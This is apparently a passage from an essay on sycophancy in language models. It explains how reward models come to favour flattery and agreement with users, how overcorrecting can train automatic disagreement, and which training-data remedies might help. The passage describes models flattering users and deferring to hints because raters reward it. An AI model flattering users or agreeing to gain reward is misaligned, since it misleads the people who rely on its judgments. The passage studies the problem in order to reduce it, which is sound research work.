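A penalty on agreement doesn't stop training from increasing flattery. Suppose half of a model's corrections include a compliment, and the compliment adds half a point to the score. Training at strength 2 then raises that share to 73%, with or without the penalty. The shopkeeper would get the right discount along with praise for a mediocre price list. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement and praise respond separately to changes in a model's internal activity, which is another reason to expect that each needs its own remedy.

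Correcting a reward model can also reverse its bias, as happened with the newer models that Fein and colleagues found to penalise long answers. Trying to remove a preference for agreement could similarly produce a preference for contradicting the user. To notice this, developers would have to test the reward model on cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human raters with rules or other models, since this avoids copying the raters' biases. But Christian and colleagues found that reward models can inherit preferences from their own pretraining. Even a model trained with a perfect answer key can learn to defer to users if their hints are usually right, as happened in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Making the hints no better than guesses prevented this.

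Making hints less accurate than random guesses would risk overcorrection. If a hint is right only 10% of the time and there are four options, a model that rejects the hinted option and guesses among the other three will be right 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among all four. Training would then reward automatic disagreement, at least until the model learned to work out the answers. Training examples that make a model disagree therefore need to include users who are right often enough that automatic disagreement does no better than guessing.

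Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on simple synthetic data, which, unlike ordinary conversations, lets developers control how often users are right. Blank and colleagues suggest using equally sycophantic models to write the preferred and rejected answers, which would address a different source of the problem, hidden differences between the models writing the answers. Neither change would stop human raters from favoring praise when they later compare the assistant's answers.

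For flattery, a better aim may be to make praise informative, as the goodeids' tail band seems to have become. Females can learn something about a male from his band because he loses tissue and weight by having it. An assistant loses nothing by giving a compliment, so developers would have to penalise undeserved ones. They could collect independent ratings of users' poems or business plans, then reward warm praise for good work and penalise it for poor work. Raters and users could still like compliments, but the assistant would no longer gain by praising everyone.
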